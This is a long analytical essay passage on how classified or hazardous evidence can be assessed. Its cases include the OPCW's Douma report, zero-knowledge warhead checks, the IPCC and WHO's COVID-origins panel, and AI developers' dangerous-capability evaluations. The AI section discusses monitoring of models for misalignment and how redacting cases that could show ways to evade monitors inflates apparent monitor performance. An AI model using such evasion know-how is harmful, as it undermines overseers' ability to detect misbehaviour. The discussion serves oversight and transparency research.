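Confidentiality caused more trouble after an attack in Douma, Syria, in 2018. The OPCW reported in 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used there. Leaked documents then revealed that some of its own staff disputed parts of the analysis. An inquiry for the organisation found in 2020 that two former inspectors had broken its confidentiality rules, and the director-general stood by the report. The breach had no bearing on whether the inspectors were right. A separate OPCW team responded better to the dispute in 2023, when it re-examined the evidence, considered alternative explanations and concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped the chlorine. If the organisation had published the disagreement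 with its original report, readers would not have first learned of it from a leak.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Treaties have usually limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count, more directly than warheads. To verify that a country is dismantling warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that the objects it presents are real warheads. But a measurement detailed enough to expose a fake could also reveal a real warhead's design.

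One solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures an object's radiation, compares the result with an agreed standard and shows only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together. Each side has reason to distrust the sealed electronics. The country whose warhead is being inspected may fear that the instrument stores measurements for inspectors to recover later, while the inspectors may fear a hidden switch that turns the light green.

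In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed in *Nature* a test that never records the secret measurement. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and used marbles to illustrate the idea.

Suppose Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to convince Bob that both contain the same number, without telling him the number. She secretly prepares two buckets, each holding 100 minus the number of marbles in a cup. If each cup holds 37, each bucket holds 63. Bob chooses at random which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in both. He would find 100 whatever the secret number was, so he can't learn it from the count.

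If the cups hold different numbers, Alice can prepare one bucket to suit each cup, but Bob has a 50% chance of pairing them the other way and catching her. If they repeat the test with freshly prepared buckets, her chance of going undetected falls to about 3% after five rounds (0.5^5) and to less than 0.1% after ten.

In the real test, the cups are two warheads, one of which the inspectors already believe is genuine. The marbles are neutrons that pass through each warhead and leave a count on a set of detectors. The owner secretly preloads the detectors with counts so that a genuine warhead brings them all to the same total. The inspectors choose which set of detectors to use with which warhead. They learn nothing about the design from a match, but a mismatch could reveal part of it, so an honest owner has to prepare carefully.

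Experiments suggest the physics works. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico used the method to tell apart arrangements of metal cubes. In 2018 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a related method, which hides the measurement by physical means, and detected fakes among mock objects containing uranium. Neither team used a real warhead, and no arms treaty yet uses a zero-knowledge test.

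The inspectors also need a genuine warhead for comparison. They could pick one at random from a deployed missile, because a country is unlikely to rely on missiles that carry dummies. But if that warhead were a fake, an identical fake would pass every round.

Even a perfect test would confirm only that two objects match. Bob learns that the two cups hold the same number of marbles, but not whether Alice has more cups in another room or what she plans to do with them. An assessor of nuclear risk needs to know such things, and also has no known example of a "low risk of war" to compare with the current situation.

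An agency can also use cryptography to prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers it used. In principle, the Department of Homeland Security could have used such a proof to show that the rankings in its 2006 bioterrorism assessment followed from its model and its experts' probabilities. This might have settled some of the dispute over arithmetic, but it could not have shown whether the probabilities were sensible or whether the model should have allowed for terrorists adapting, which were the more important questions.

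### Whether outsiders should trust vetted experts

Broad judgements about risk therefore still depend on people who have seen the evidence, and outsiders have good reasons to doubt those people. The agency that holds the secrets usually decides who gets access, and it may prefer people it already knows. Vetting also excludes anyone who refuses a duty of silence, as Howard Morland did in the hydrogen bomb case. Those who accept it may hesitate to criticise an agency that could end their access.

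The choice of reviewers affects how much their approval should raise a reader's confidence. Suppose reviewers chosen by an agency would approve 95% of sound assessments and 60% of unsound ones. A reader who initially gave an assessment a 50% chance of being sound should be only 61% confident in it after they approve it. Now suppose the agency's critics helped choose the reviewers, and this panel would approve 80% of sound assessments and 20% of unsound ones. Its approval should make the same reader 80% confident, although it would also wrongly reject more sound assessments.

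One reply to the objection is to let more people contribute. An official told a UK Parliament committee that the government was considering letting academics volunteer information for its classified assessment, instead of always choosing the experts itself. Officials might hear from critics they would not have invited, but they might also receive more contributions than they could read. The volunteers still would not see what the government did with their evidence.

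A stronger reply is to give access to people with opposing interests, as the Salisbury case illustrates. A government is less likely to publish a false summary if a hostile government can read the full report and expose it. This works best for evidence that is safe to share with rivals. Sharing a weapon design or a dangerous biological method this way would be reckless, because each additional reader could misuse or leak it.

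Later disclosure can show whether the vetted experts deserved trust, as the COVID-19 inquiry did. People who expect an outsider to read their files have a reason to be careful. But disclosure works only if officials keep honest records, and it comes too late to prevent the catastrophe whose risk the experts assessed.

Gatekeepers could also disclose who the reviewers are, who chose them, how many requests were refused and whether any reviewer disagreed with the conclusion. Some reviewers may need anonymity for their safety, but publishing the number of researchers IBBIS has turned away seems unlikely to help an attacker.

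## How an international panel could judge what it cannot publish

A government can let chosen outsiders read its secrets because it controls both the files and the vetting. An international panel cannot do the same, since no security clearance is valid in every country. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, and Russia and China do not accept them. NATO members recognise one another's vetting for some shared secrets, but rivals have no such arrangement. If a few panel members used clearances from their own governments, they would know things they could not tell their colleagues, who would then have to guess whether an objection was based on evidence or national loyalty.

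A state can also disclose only the secrets that suit it. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. His main source was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. Some intelligence officers already doubted Curveball, but the council heard only the claim, and Powell later said that nobody had told him about the doubts either. Such episodes give governments good reason to distrust a rival's secret evidence even when it is sound.

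Proposals for an international panel on global catastrophic risk often use the IPCC as their model, but this doesn't settle how the panel would handle evidence it could not cite. The UN based its 2025 Global Risk Report on a survey of more than 1,000 people from governments, business, universities and civil society. A survey doesn't require secret information, but it collects opinions about dangers rather than evidence of them.

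### How the IPCC's rules would meet secrecy

The IPCC has never needed a rule for classified evidence, because little climate science is secret. Under the literature annex to its procedures (IPCC 2018), report authors give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may use other material, such as a company's report, if they check its quality. If the public cannot obtain a source, they must give the IPCC a copy for reviewers who ask to read it. They may not cite scientific results that somebody has merely told them. The IPCC could therefore use an intelligence agency's report only if the agency let reviewers read it, and could not use a spoken briefing at all.

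The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* sets out three stages of review. Experts comment on a draft, then experts and governments comment on a revised one, and finally governments review the summary for policymakers. People can register as expert reviewers by declaring their own expertise. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received more than 78,000 comments. The decisions in IPCC (2011) covered anonymous review, among other subjects, but reviewers' names still appear beside their published comments.

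A draft that so many people can read is almost public already, so a panel on biological risk would have to remove hazardous passages before the review began. Publishing comments under reviewers' names would also keep some of the best-informed reviewers from commenting. An intelligence officer who wrote "this is wrong" beside a sentence about a weapons programme, for example, would be disclosing a secret.

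Another IPCC rule would work better under secrecy. Each chapter has review editors, who check that the authors deal properly with comments. They must also make sure that an annex describes any significant scientific disagreement that remains (IPCC, 2024). Panel members could still explain publicly why they interpret the open evidence differently, but a member who disagreed because of secret information could say only that this was the reason.

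Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, while the authors can refuse wording that the full report does not support. This gives the text unusual authority, because a government that has approved every sentence cannot easily disown it later. It also gives each government a way to remove material. In 2014 governments cut a breakdown of emissions by countries' income from one summary, but the full report kept it, so readers could see what had been removed. If the evidence were classified, readers could not check the summary in this way. A government could demand a deletion on security grounds without explaining it, and neither the authors nor other governments could tell whether the sentence was dangerous to publish or the government just disliked it.

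### The inquiry into the origin of COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) has already had an international panel assess the origins of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, without much of the relevant evidence. In 2021 it created the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), whose 27 members served as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. After 52 meetings, SAGO published WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). The members relied mainly on peer-reviewed papers and had no raw data from any source. They also read governments' intelligence reports and talked to journalists who had interviewed animal traders around Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors found the first known cases.

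The group considered four explanations and gave each a different kind of verdict.

| Explanation | SAGO's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The virus spread naturally from animals, directly or through an intermediate species | Best supported by the available evidence | Early cases and traces of the virus clustered around a market that sold live wild animals |
| An accident during field research or in a laboratory | Neither ruled out nor proved | China did not supply the records needed to assess it |
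| Frozen products carried the virus into China | No new evidence for it since 2022 | Nothing showed that anyone caught the virus this way |
| Scientists altered the virus, and it then escaped | Not supported | The supposed signs of alteration also arise in natural coronaviruses |

The case for an animal origin depends heavily on the Huanan seafood market. About a third of the early patients with known movements had a link to the market, and many others lived nearby. Swabs from some stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from animals that can catch it. But investigators tested few susceptible species, and many animals were probably gone before anyone could sample them. SAGO could not tell whether the virus first infected people at the market or an infected person brought it there.

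WHO asked China for more than 500 genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale and the farms they came from, and the health and safety records of laboratories in Wuhan. China did not supply them. Staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses, gave verbal assurances about their procedures, but the international team that visited in 2021 did not physically inspect the laboratory. In April 2025 the Chinese government said its part of the search was finished and proposed investigating laboratories in other countries instead.

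Other governments withheld evidence too. WHO asked the United States for the data behind its intelligence assessments and did not get them. Germany replied that its report was still in preparation. By then, German newspapers had reported that the country's foreign intelligence service privately put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95%. SAGO could not use this estimate without the reasoning behind it.

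Access to secrets had not produced agreement inside the US government either. In 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured an animal origin for the virus. The FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident, for different reasons, and the CIA and one other agency were undecided. Nearly all of them agreed that nobody had engineered the virus.

### What SAGO's wording did well and badly

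SAGO's most useful decision was to distinguish an explanation that lacks support from one it has not been allowed to test. WHO's public announcement made this distinction less clear. In it, director-general Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table" (WHO, 2025), which could suggest that SAGO had found them equally plausible.

SAGO favoured an animal origin based on the "weight of available evidence", but this standard tends to favour whichever explanation is easier to study. Evidence of an accident would be mostly in laboratory records that China controls, while much of the evidence from the market had appeared in scientific journals. This difference in access favours an animal origin only partly, because China also withheld evidence about farms and traders that might have strengthened that case.

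Refusals like China's are usually weak evidence of guilt. Suppose a government that had caused an accident would withhold its laboratory records 95% of the time, and one that had not would withhold them 80% of the time because it resents foreign inspectors. Someone who initially thought an accident 50% likely should raise that only to 54% after a refusal. A refusal is much stronger evidence when the government normally opens its records.

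Five members dissented in some way. Yungui Yang of China, Vladimir Dedkov of Russia and Sowath Ly of Cambodia asked WHO not to list them as authors. Carlos Morel did the same and resigned two weeks before publication. Maria Guzman of Cuba remained an author, but a footnote records that she opposed evaluating a laboratory accident at all. The report gives no reasons for the other four, so readers cannot tell whether they objected to the science, the procedure or the politics. Tedros rightly told reporters that disagreement was "to be expected", according to Global News, but an annex of the kind the IPCC requires would have given readers more information about it.

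The group's report contains an official list of what WHO asked for, who refused and which studies are still possible. Independent investigators could not have put those requests to governments with the same authority. Critics still thought the group had achieved little. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) quotes one who said the report added "almost nothing" to the work of a few independent investigators, which is probably fair as a judgement on new facts.

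In February 2026, 23 of the 27 original members restated their conclusions in Nature's *COVID's origins*, still not certain when, where or how the virus first infected people. The United States had left WHO the month before, so WHO now has less influence over one of the governments whose files it wants. In April WHO proposed 24 members for a second term, eight of whom had served in the first (WHO's *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026)). None of the 24 works in Russia or mainland China, though one works in Hong Kong. Without members from those countries, the group may reach agreement more easily, but China may also be readier to dismiss its conclusions.

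### The proposed scientific body for the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has no permanent body of scientific advisers. In 2022 its members decided to develop one, and gave the task to a working group in which every state must agree. At a session in August 2025 the chair proposed giving the new body reporting powers based on those of the scientific board that advises the chemical weapons inspectorate. Delegates then argued about what "consensus" would mean in the new body's reports, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), a daily account by the analyst Richard Guthrie.

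The proposals rely on states' goodwill, since a government with secret evidence of a new danger would decide for itself whether to mention it. The main set of measures in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) encourages governments to voluntarily share their views on the opportunities and risks of scientific advances, including what those advances could mean for compliance and verification. It also encourages them to look ahead, again voluntarily, for technologies that people could misuse.

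The chemical weapons treaty is also a limited model. Its inspectorate can receive and protect confidential reports, but the biological weapons treaty has only a support unit with a handful of staff. A government willing to share information in confidence would therefore have nowhere comparable to send it.

States have long agreed that the scientific advisers should act as individuals. In August 2026 they were still arguing about how to balance membership between regions, whether the advisers should report every year or every five years, and what should happen if one concealed a conflict of interest (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)). Secrecy complicates the last question, because a scientist who has worked on a classified biodefence programme has an obvious conflict of interest but may commit a crime by disclosing it.

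As of early December 2026, the scientific body does not exist. The working group failed to adopt its report in December 2025 and has met twice since. By the second day of its August session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 90.6% of the text, but none of it binds anyone until they agree on all of it. Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Iran and Russia have raised objections, and the United States has objected to particular passages, including one on the selection of experts. The group's last scheduled session opens on 7 December. Its report would go to a conference of all members in 2027, and the chair has warned that anything the conference does not put into effect immediately might have to wait until 2032.

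### A worked example: judging the risk of an engineered pandemic

The following procedure is a construction from these precedents. No such panel exists, and all its figures are invented.

The panel starts by publishing its questions: how much harm an engineered pandemic could do, how well countries could limit it, and whether the danger is growing. It also publishes a list of what it will not collect, such as laboratory methods and comparisons of particular pathogens. Members serve as individuals, and none accepts a security clearance for the work, so no member has to keep evidence from the others. Members who have done secret work say that they have, even if the details must stay secret.

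Next, the members review the open evidence. They follow the IPCC's rule that reviewers must be able to read every source, and use parametric analysis to estimate the consequences without choosing a pathogen. Suppose a disease would infect between 10% and 40% of the world's 8 billion people before a vaccine arrived, and kill between 0.5% and 5% of those infected. It would then kill between 4 million and 160 million people. Halving the infections before the vaccine arrived would halve the deaths in every case, so the panel can recommend faster vaccines without knowing which figures are right.

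The probability of such a pandemic is much less certain, so the panel reports the possible death toll separately from any probability estimates, which it prints as the opinions of named experts.

The panel then sends every government the same short set of questions. One is whether the government holds any information that contradicts a listed conclusion, and the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "we will not say". The panel publishes the questions, the answers and the names of governments that did not reply. If a government volunteers evidence that others cannot inspect, the panel may report it as that government's claim but may not base a conclusion on it. SAGO treated intelligence reports similarly, reading them for new facts but giving priority to peer-reviewed research.

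The hazard review comes before any outside review, because hundreds of reviewers could not keep a draft private. A few biosecurity experts who did not write the draft read it as an attacker might, looking especially for rankings and combinations of facts. They propose cuts, and the panel decides on each by majority vote. The panel does not ask governments to check the draft for secrets, because a request to delete a passage could confirm that the panel had guessed correctly. The published report gives the number of cuts and a general reason for each.

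After open review, the panel publishes its report without line-by-line approval from governments. Governments can add signed comments, and members who disagree must give their reasons in an annex. The panel loses some of the authority that the IPCC gets from government approval, but no government can delete a sentence by citing information it keeps secret.

The table shows how the panel might handle different statements.

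| Statement | Where it appears | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic of this general kind could kill 4 million to 160 million people | Public report | Readers can repeat the calculation, and it describes no pathogen |
| Of the 60 countries that replied, 45 say they have an adequate plan | Public report, with the number that did not reply | It shows where preparation is weak without identifying a particular gap |
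| Why one country's laboratories would be slow to notice an outbreak | Restricted to that country's health officials | They can fix the weakness, and an attacker could exploit it |
| Which published findings would help an attacker most | Restricted to vetted experts through tiered access, or never written down | The ranking would save an attacker work |
| Whether any group is now preparing an attack | "Cannot be judged" | The evidence, if there is any, is secret intelligence |
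| Whether any state has a hidden weapons programme | "Cannot be judged" | States are not obliged to admit inspectors |

When the panel rates a question "cannot be judged", it should explain what evidence would settle the question, who probably holds that evidence and whether the panel asked for it. It should also distinguish evidence that somebody is withholding from evidence that nobody has collected. The IPCC's usual scale, which rates evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", does not make this distinction. SAGO tried to make it in a list of outstanding studies, but for several of them it could say only that either nobody had done the work or nobody had published it.

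### Manipulation, leaks and false reassurance

States could manipulate this panel most easily by staying silent. Suppose 60 of 190 countries answer the question about preparedness, and 45 of them, or 75%, say they have an adequate plan. Even if every reply is true, the share of all countries with an adequate plan could be anywhere from 24% to 92%. Governments that answer honestly also expose weaknesses that others can hide by refusing. The panel can reduce this unfairness by listing refusals as prominently as bad results.

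Its rule on uninspected evidence would have kept a claim like Powell's out of the conclusions, but the rule would do less about research that a government controls from the start. Chinese scientists reported finding no antibodies to the virus in 43,850 blood samples collected in Wuhan before the first known cases. SAGO took the result as a sign that the virus had not been spreading widely there. The finding may well be right, but outsiders could not retest the blood. A panel that excluded all such studies would lose much of its evidence, so it has to use them and say who controls the samples.

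Leaks are likely whatever the panel does. In December 2012 an expert reviewer posted a draft IPCC report online nine months before its publication. A leaked list of the findings most useful to an attacker could be dangerous rather than merely embarrassing, as a leaked climate draft is. The panel could limit what might leak by refusing security clearances and by destroying the passages it cuts instead of filing them. But if it destroyed them, nobody could later check whether the cuts were justified. The panel should probably keep copies of most cut passages with a trusted institution, and destroy only those so hazardous that a leak would be worse than a decision nobody can review.

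False reassurance is harder to prevent because it depends on how other people use the report. SAGO noted that nobody had presented evidence of a laboratory accident beyond speculation, but said it could not rule one out without the missing records. Quoting only the first half makes it seem that SAGO rejected a possibility it could not test. Governments could also use "cannot be judged" as a reason to do nothing.

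In experiments published in 2009, David Budescu and his colleagues found that readers took "very likely", which the IPCC had defined as a probability of 90% or more, to mean a much lower probability. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. A panel has no number to print beside "cannot be judged", but it could put the phrase next to the main findings in its summary and add what a cautious government should do in the meantime. For example, faster vaccines would save lives in either an engineered or a natural pandemic, so a government can fund them without knowing whether anyone is planning an attack.

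## Secrecy and hazard in the assessment of dangerous AI capabilities

A panel on engineered pandemics would put most of its questions to governments, but it would also have to ask a handful of companies whether AI models could help people make biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers test their models for dangerous abilities, usually before release, and largely decide for themselves how much of the evidence to publish.

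Developers withhold evidence because it could help an attacker, because a government has classified it, or because it is commercially valuable. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, lets them redact the safety documents they publish on any of these grounds. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

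### From a test to a public report

A company that wants to know whether a new model could help a novice produce a dangerous virus might ask specialists to write questions about laboratory problems. Its researchers then test the model on the questions, often using a version without the filters that block dangerous answers, and compare its score with those of human experts. Managers then decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. The company summarises the work in a system card, a report published with the model.

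The system card includes the score, a description of the test and the company's conclusion, but leaves out most of the evidence. The company withholds the model's answers because some of them may help an attacker. It usually withholds the questions too, partly for the same reason and partly because a later model could learn published answers during training, which would invalidate the test.

A test score is hard to interpret by itself. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly is more alarming if virologists average 40% than if they average 90%. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard, *STREAM*, to make such results easier to judge, beginning with chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they graded it, how hard they tried to get the best performance from the model, how well people did, and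 how the results led to their conclusion. Almost all of this information concerns the test rather than weapons, so developers can publish it with little risk. But a developer could follow the standard and still report a wrong score, and readers would not know unless somebody outside the company had seen the results.

The table shows what developers typically publish and withhold.

| Evidence | What the public usually gets | What stays private | Likely main reason |
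|---|---|---|---|
| Biology tests | Scores, comparisons with people, a conclusion | Most questions and the model's answers | Hazard |
| Nuclear tests that government specialists run | The fact that they took place | The results | State secrecy |
| Monitoring of models inside the company | A general description and some test results | Some examples of what the monitors caught or missed | Security or commercial interest; readers often cannot tell which |
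| Training methods and unreleased models | Very little | Nearly everything | Commercial interest |

Developers publish some evidence that embarrasses them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released on 14 August, covers biological and chemical weapons as well as the risk that the company's models act against their developers' wishes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. An attacker could do little with that fact in August, because the gap had closed by then. Similarly, the Paraphrase Project's researchers delayed their paper until suppliers had fixed the weakness it described.

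Sometimes the public gets a conclusion with hardly any evidence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company has strong biological safeguards because it has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". The quotation does not show how large the effect was or whether the participants were beginners. The safeguards themselves are better evidence, because a company that thought its model harmless would be unlikely to spend money on them and annoy legitimate customers.

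### Testing models against nuclear secrets

A developer can hire virologists to mark a model's answers about viruses, but a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons is harder to assess because the correct answers to the most important questions are secret. A physicist without a clearance may be unable to tell whether a model has explained a design principle correctly or made a convincing mistake. OpenAI wrote in the December 2024 system card for its o1 model that its testers had no classified information, which limited how well they could assess the model on the steps of weapons development, and that a full evaluation would require the Department of Energy's help.

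A successful test could also put the developer in breach of the law. US nuclear weapons data is classified as Restricted Data from the moment it is created, and under the government's interpretation this would presumably include data that a company's AI model generates. A company that pushed its model to produce the best possible answers might therefore hold Restricted Data on ordinary computers without knowing it.

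Anthropic's solution was to have the government test its Claude models. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began doing so in 2024, using specialists who know the secrets. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained that it receives only high-level measurements and guidance from NNSA and does not publish the results. The specialists can recognise a dangerous answer but cannot tell the developer exactly why it is dangerous. The developer then has to fix a problem it may not fully understand, and the public does not know how serious the problem was.

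NNSA shared some of this knowledge with Anthropic by writing a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list general enough that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read it. Anthropic used the list to build an automatic filter. In August 2025 it reported that, in a test on artificial prompts, the filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

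This result is useful, but it measures how well the safeguard works rather than how dangerous the model is. Missing about 5% of dangerous prompts hardly matters if the model provides no more information than a library, but it matters a great deal if the model can correct a weapon designer's mistakes. NNSA knows which is closer to the truth. It could probably give a yes or no answer on whether each new model helps more than public sources do, without revealing design information. A "yes" would still be an attention hazard, so NNSA might reasonably publish it only after the safeguards were in place.

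Government AI institutes face a similar choice about how much to report. In May 2024 what is now the UK AI Security Institute published test results for five leading models, including results on chemistry and biology, but identified the models only by colours. Readers could see roughly what AI could do but not which company's model was most dangerous. Withholding the names protected companies from comparison and probably encouraged them to cooperate.

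In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) scrutinises unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not identify the models or the reasons.

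VandeHei approves of the government's approach, and officials may well have prevented some harm. But secret rejections distort the evidence available to everyone else. Suppose a panel examined ten released models and found none that could help with a nuclear weapon. It might conclude that such models did not yet exist, when officials had blocked the release of two. The government could prevent this mistake by publishing the number of models it has held back each year and the general type of danger, such as biology or computer security.

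### What METR could see and the public could not

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had unusually good access to the material a developer removes from its public reports. Anthropic shared drafts of its report with and without the redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received a version that included five passages missing from the public one and assessed whether the cuts were justified.

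The most informative case is Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

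The public version has an appendix on how Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company, with sections on tests of the monitors and on their limitations. Even a careful reader of this material could have come away too confident, because the missing examples were all reasons for less confidence.

Redaction can cause this bias even when a company does not intend to mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company knows of 30 cases in which a model misbehaved, and that its monitors caught 20 of them, or 67%. The company withholds 10 cases because describing them might show how to evade the monitors. The monitors naturally did worst in these cases, so suppose they caught only 2 of the 10. The public report then accurately describes 20 cases, of which the monitors caught 18, or 90%.

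The company could correct most of the bias by publishing the totals. A statement such as "The monitors caught 20 of 30 cases, and we describe 20 cases here" would give an attacker almost no help. The same bias arises when a government withholds reports of its most serious nuclear weapons accidents and releases reports of the minor ones, which makes its safety procedures look better than they are.

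The redactions affected METR's confidence in Anthropic's safeguards more than they affected its verdict. METR agreed that the risk was low, and its main reason was the models' limited abilities, which outsiders can partly check. As models become more capable, the case for safety will have to rely more on monitoring and other safeguards, and outsiders have a harder time seeing the evidence for those. Redactions made little difference to the verdict in 2026, but they could determine the verdict in later assessments.

 

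Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The three reviewers disclosed this at the top of their review and said that Anthropic had redacted nothing. They said that in response to its comments they had made minor wording changes, clarified some points and improved part of their methodology, but that none of their conclusions had changed. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto makes a series of reviews harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers would criticise 40 of every 100 reports, and companies blocked half of the critical reviews. The public would see 60 favourable reviews and 20 critical ones, so 75% would be favourable instead of 60%.

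Later terms were better. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team had. Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. It could still redact non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

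Readers of the 2008 review of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism assessment had no such statement, though providing one takes very little effort. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) included a similar statement covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Better access does not settle how to interpret the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to ask outsiders to verify companies' safety claims, because the companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. If she is right, six people with full access may reach a better judgement than the public can, but others will still have to take it largely on trust. Publishing more of the evidence would let other researchers debate the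 methods, which is necessary while the science is young.

### Two international panels on AI

International panels have less access than METR. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations. Its writers had no right to see companies' private results or governments' secrets, so they relied on published evidence and described the gaps in it.

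The report also uses companies' behaviour as evidence, noting that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This is a sensible way to avoid an information hazard, since readers learn that the companies were worried without seeing the tests. But it works only for developers who respond to bad results. A company that ran no tests, or ignored the results, would look the same as one whose model was safe.

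The UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and are to produce a yearly summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The panel's mandate excludes military uses, so it can avoid some of the most heavily classified evidence, much as the UN panel on nuclear war avoids estimating how likely a war is. The exclusion does not help with terrorist misuse, where the best evidence may be in company test results or intelligence agency files that the panel has no power to demand.

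Both panels could ask companies whether they hold any result that contradicts the panel's conclusion, as the imagined pandemic panel would ask governments. This might work better with companies than with governments. Perhaps ten developers hold most of the important evidence, so a refusal to answer would stand out, and a false "no" could lead investors or customers to sue. Companies would worry about helping competitors, but a one-word answer would reveal little.

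### The dispute over cryptographic weaknesses

In the second half of 2026, AI developers had to decide what to publish about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

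Outsiders could also check the results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it works. The AES result is harder to check because it speeds up an attack that remains impractical. A computer can verify a formal proof of such a result, but human experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

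On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The companies did not want to publish these discoveries. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies' assurance that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless urged the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects early reactions, including one from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that he had been briefed but could not yet give all the details.

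The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report. VandeHei later reported that the administration had made such a request and that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

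The two companies issued a joint statement on 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published. They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The statement does not mention a request to pause.

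The government probably had to ask because its classification rules do not normally cover a private company's own mathematics. It has relied on persuasion before. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped invent the zero-knowledge proof, argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

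Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her. If four other groups each had an independent 20% chance of finding the same weaknesses within a year, the chance that at least one would find them is 59%. A pause by the first two would not change that figure, but it would delay their warning about any further weaknesses.

The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work, and China cannot steal a discovery the companies have not made. The decision to pause therefore depends on whether a rival is more likely to steal a finding or to reach it independently, and on how quickly defenders can use the warning. Goldwasser's case is stronger if the companies have good security, but outsiders cannot judge that security well because describing it in detail would help a thief.

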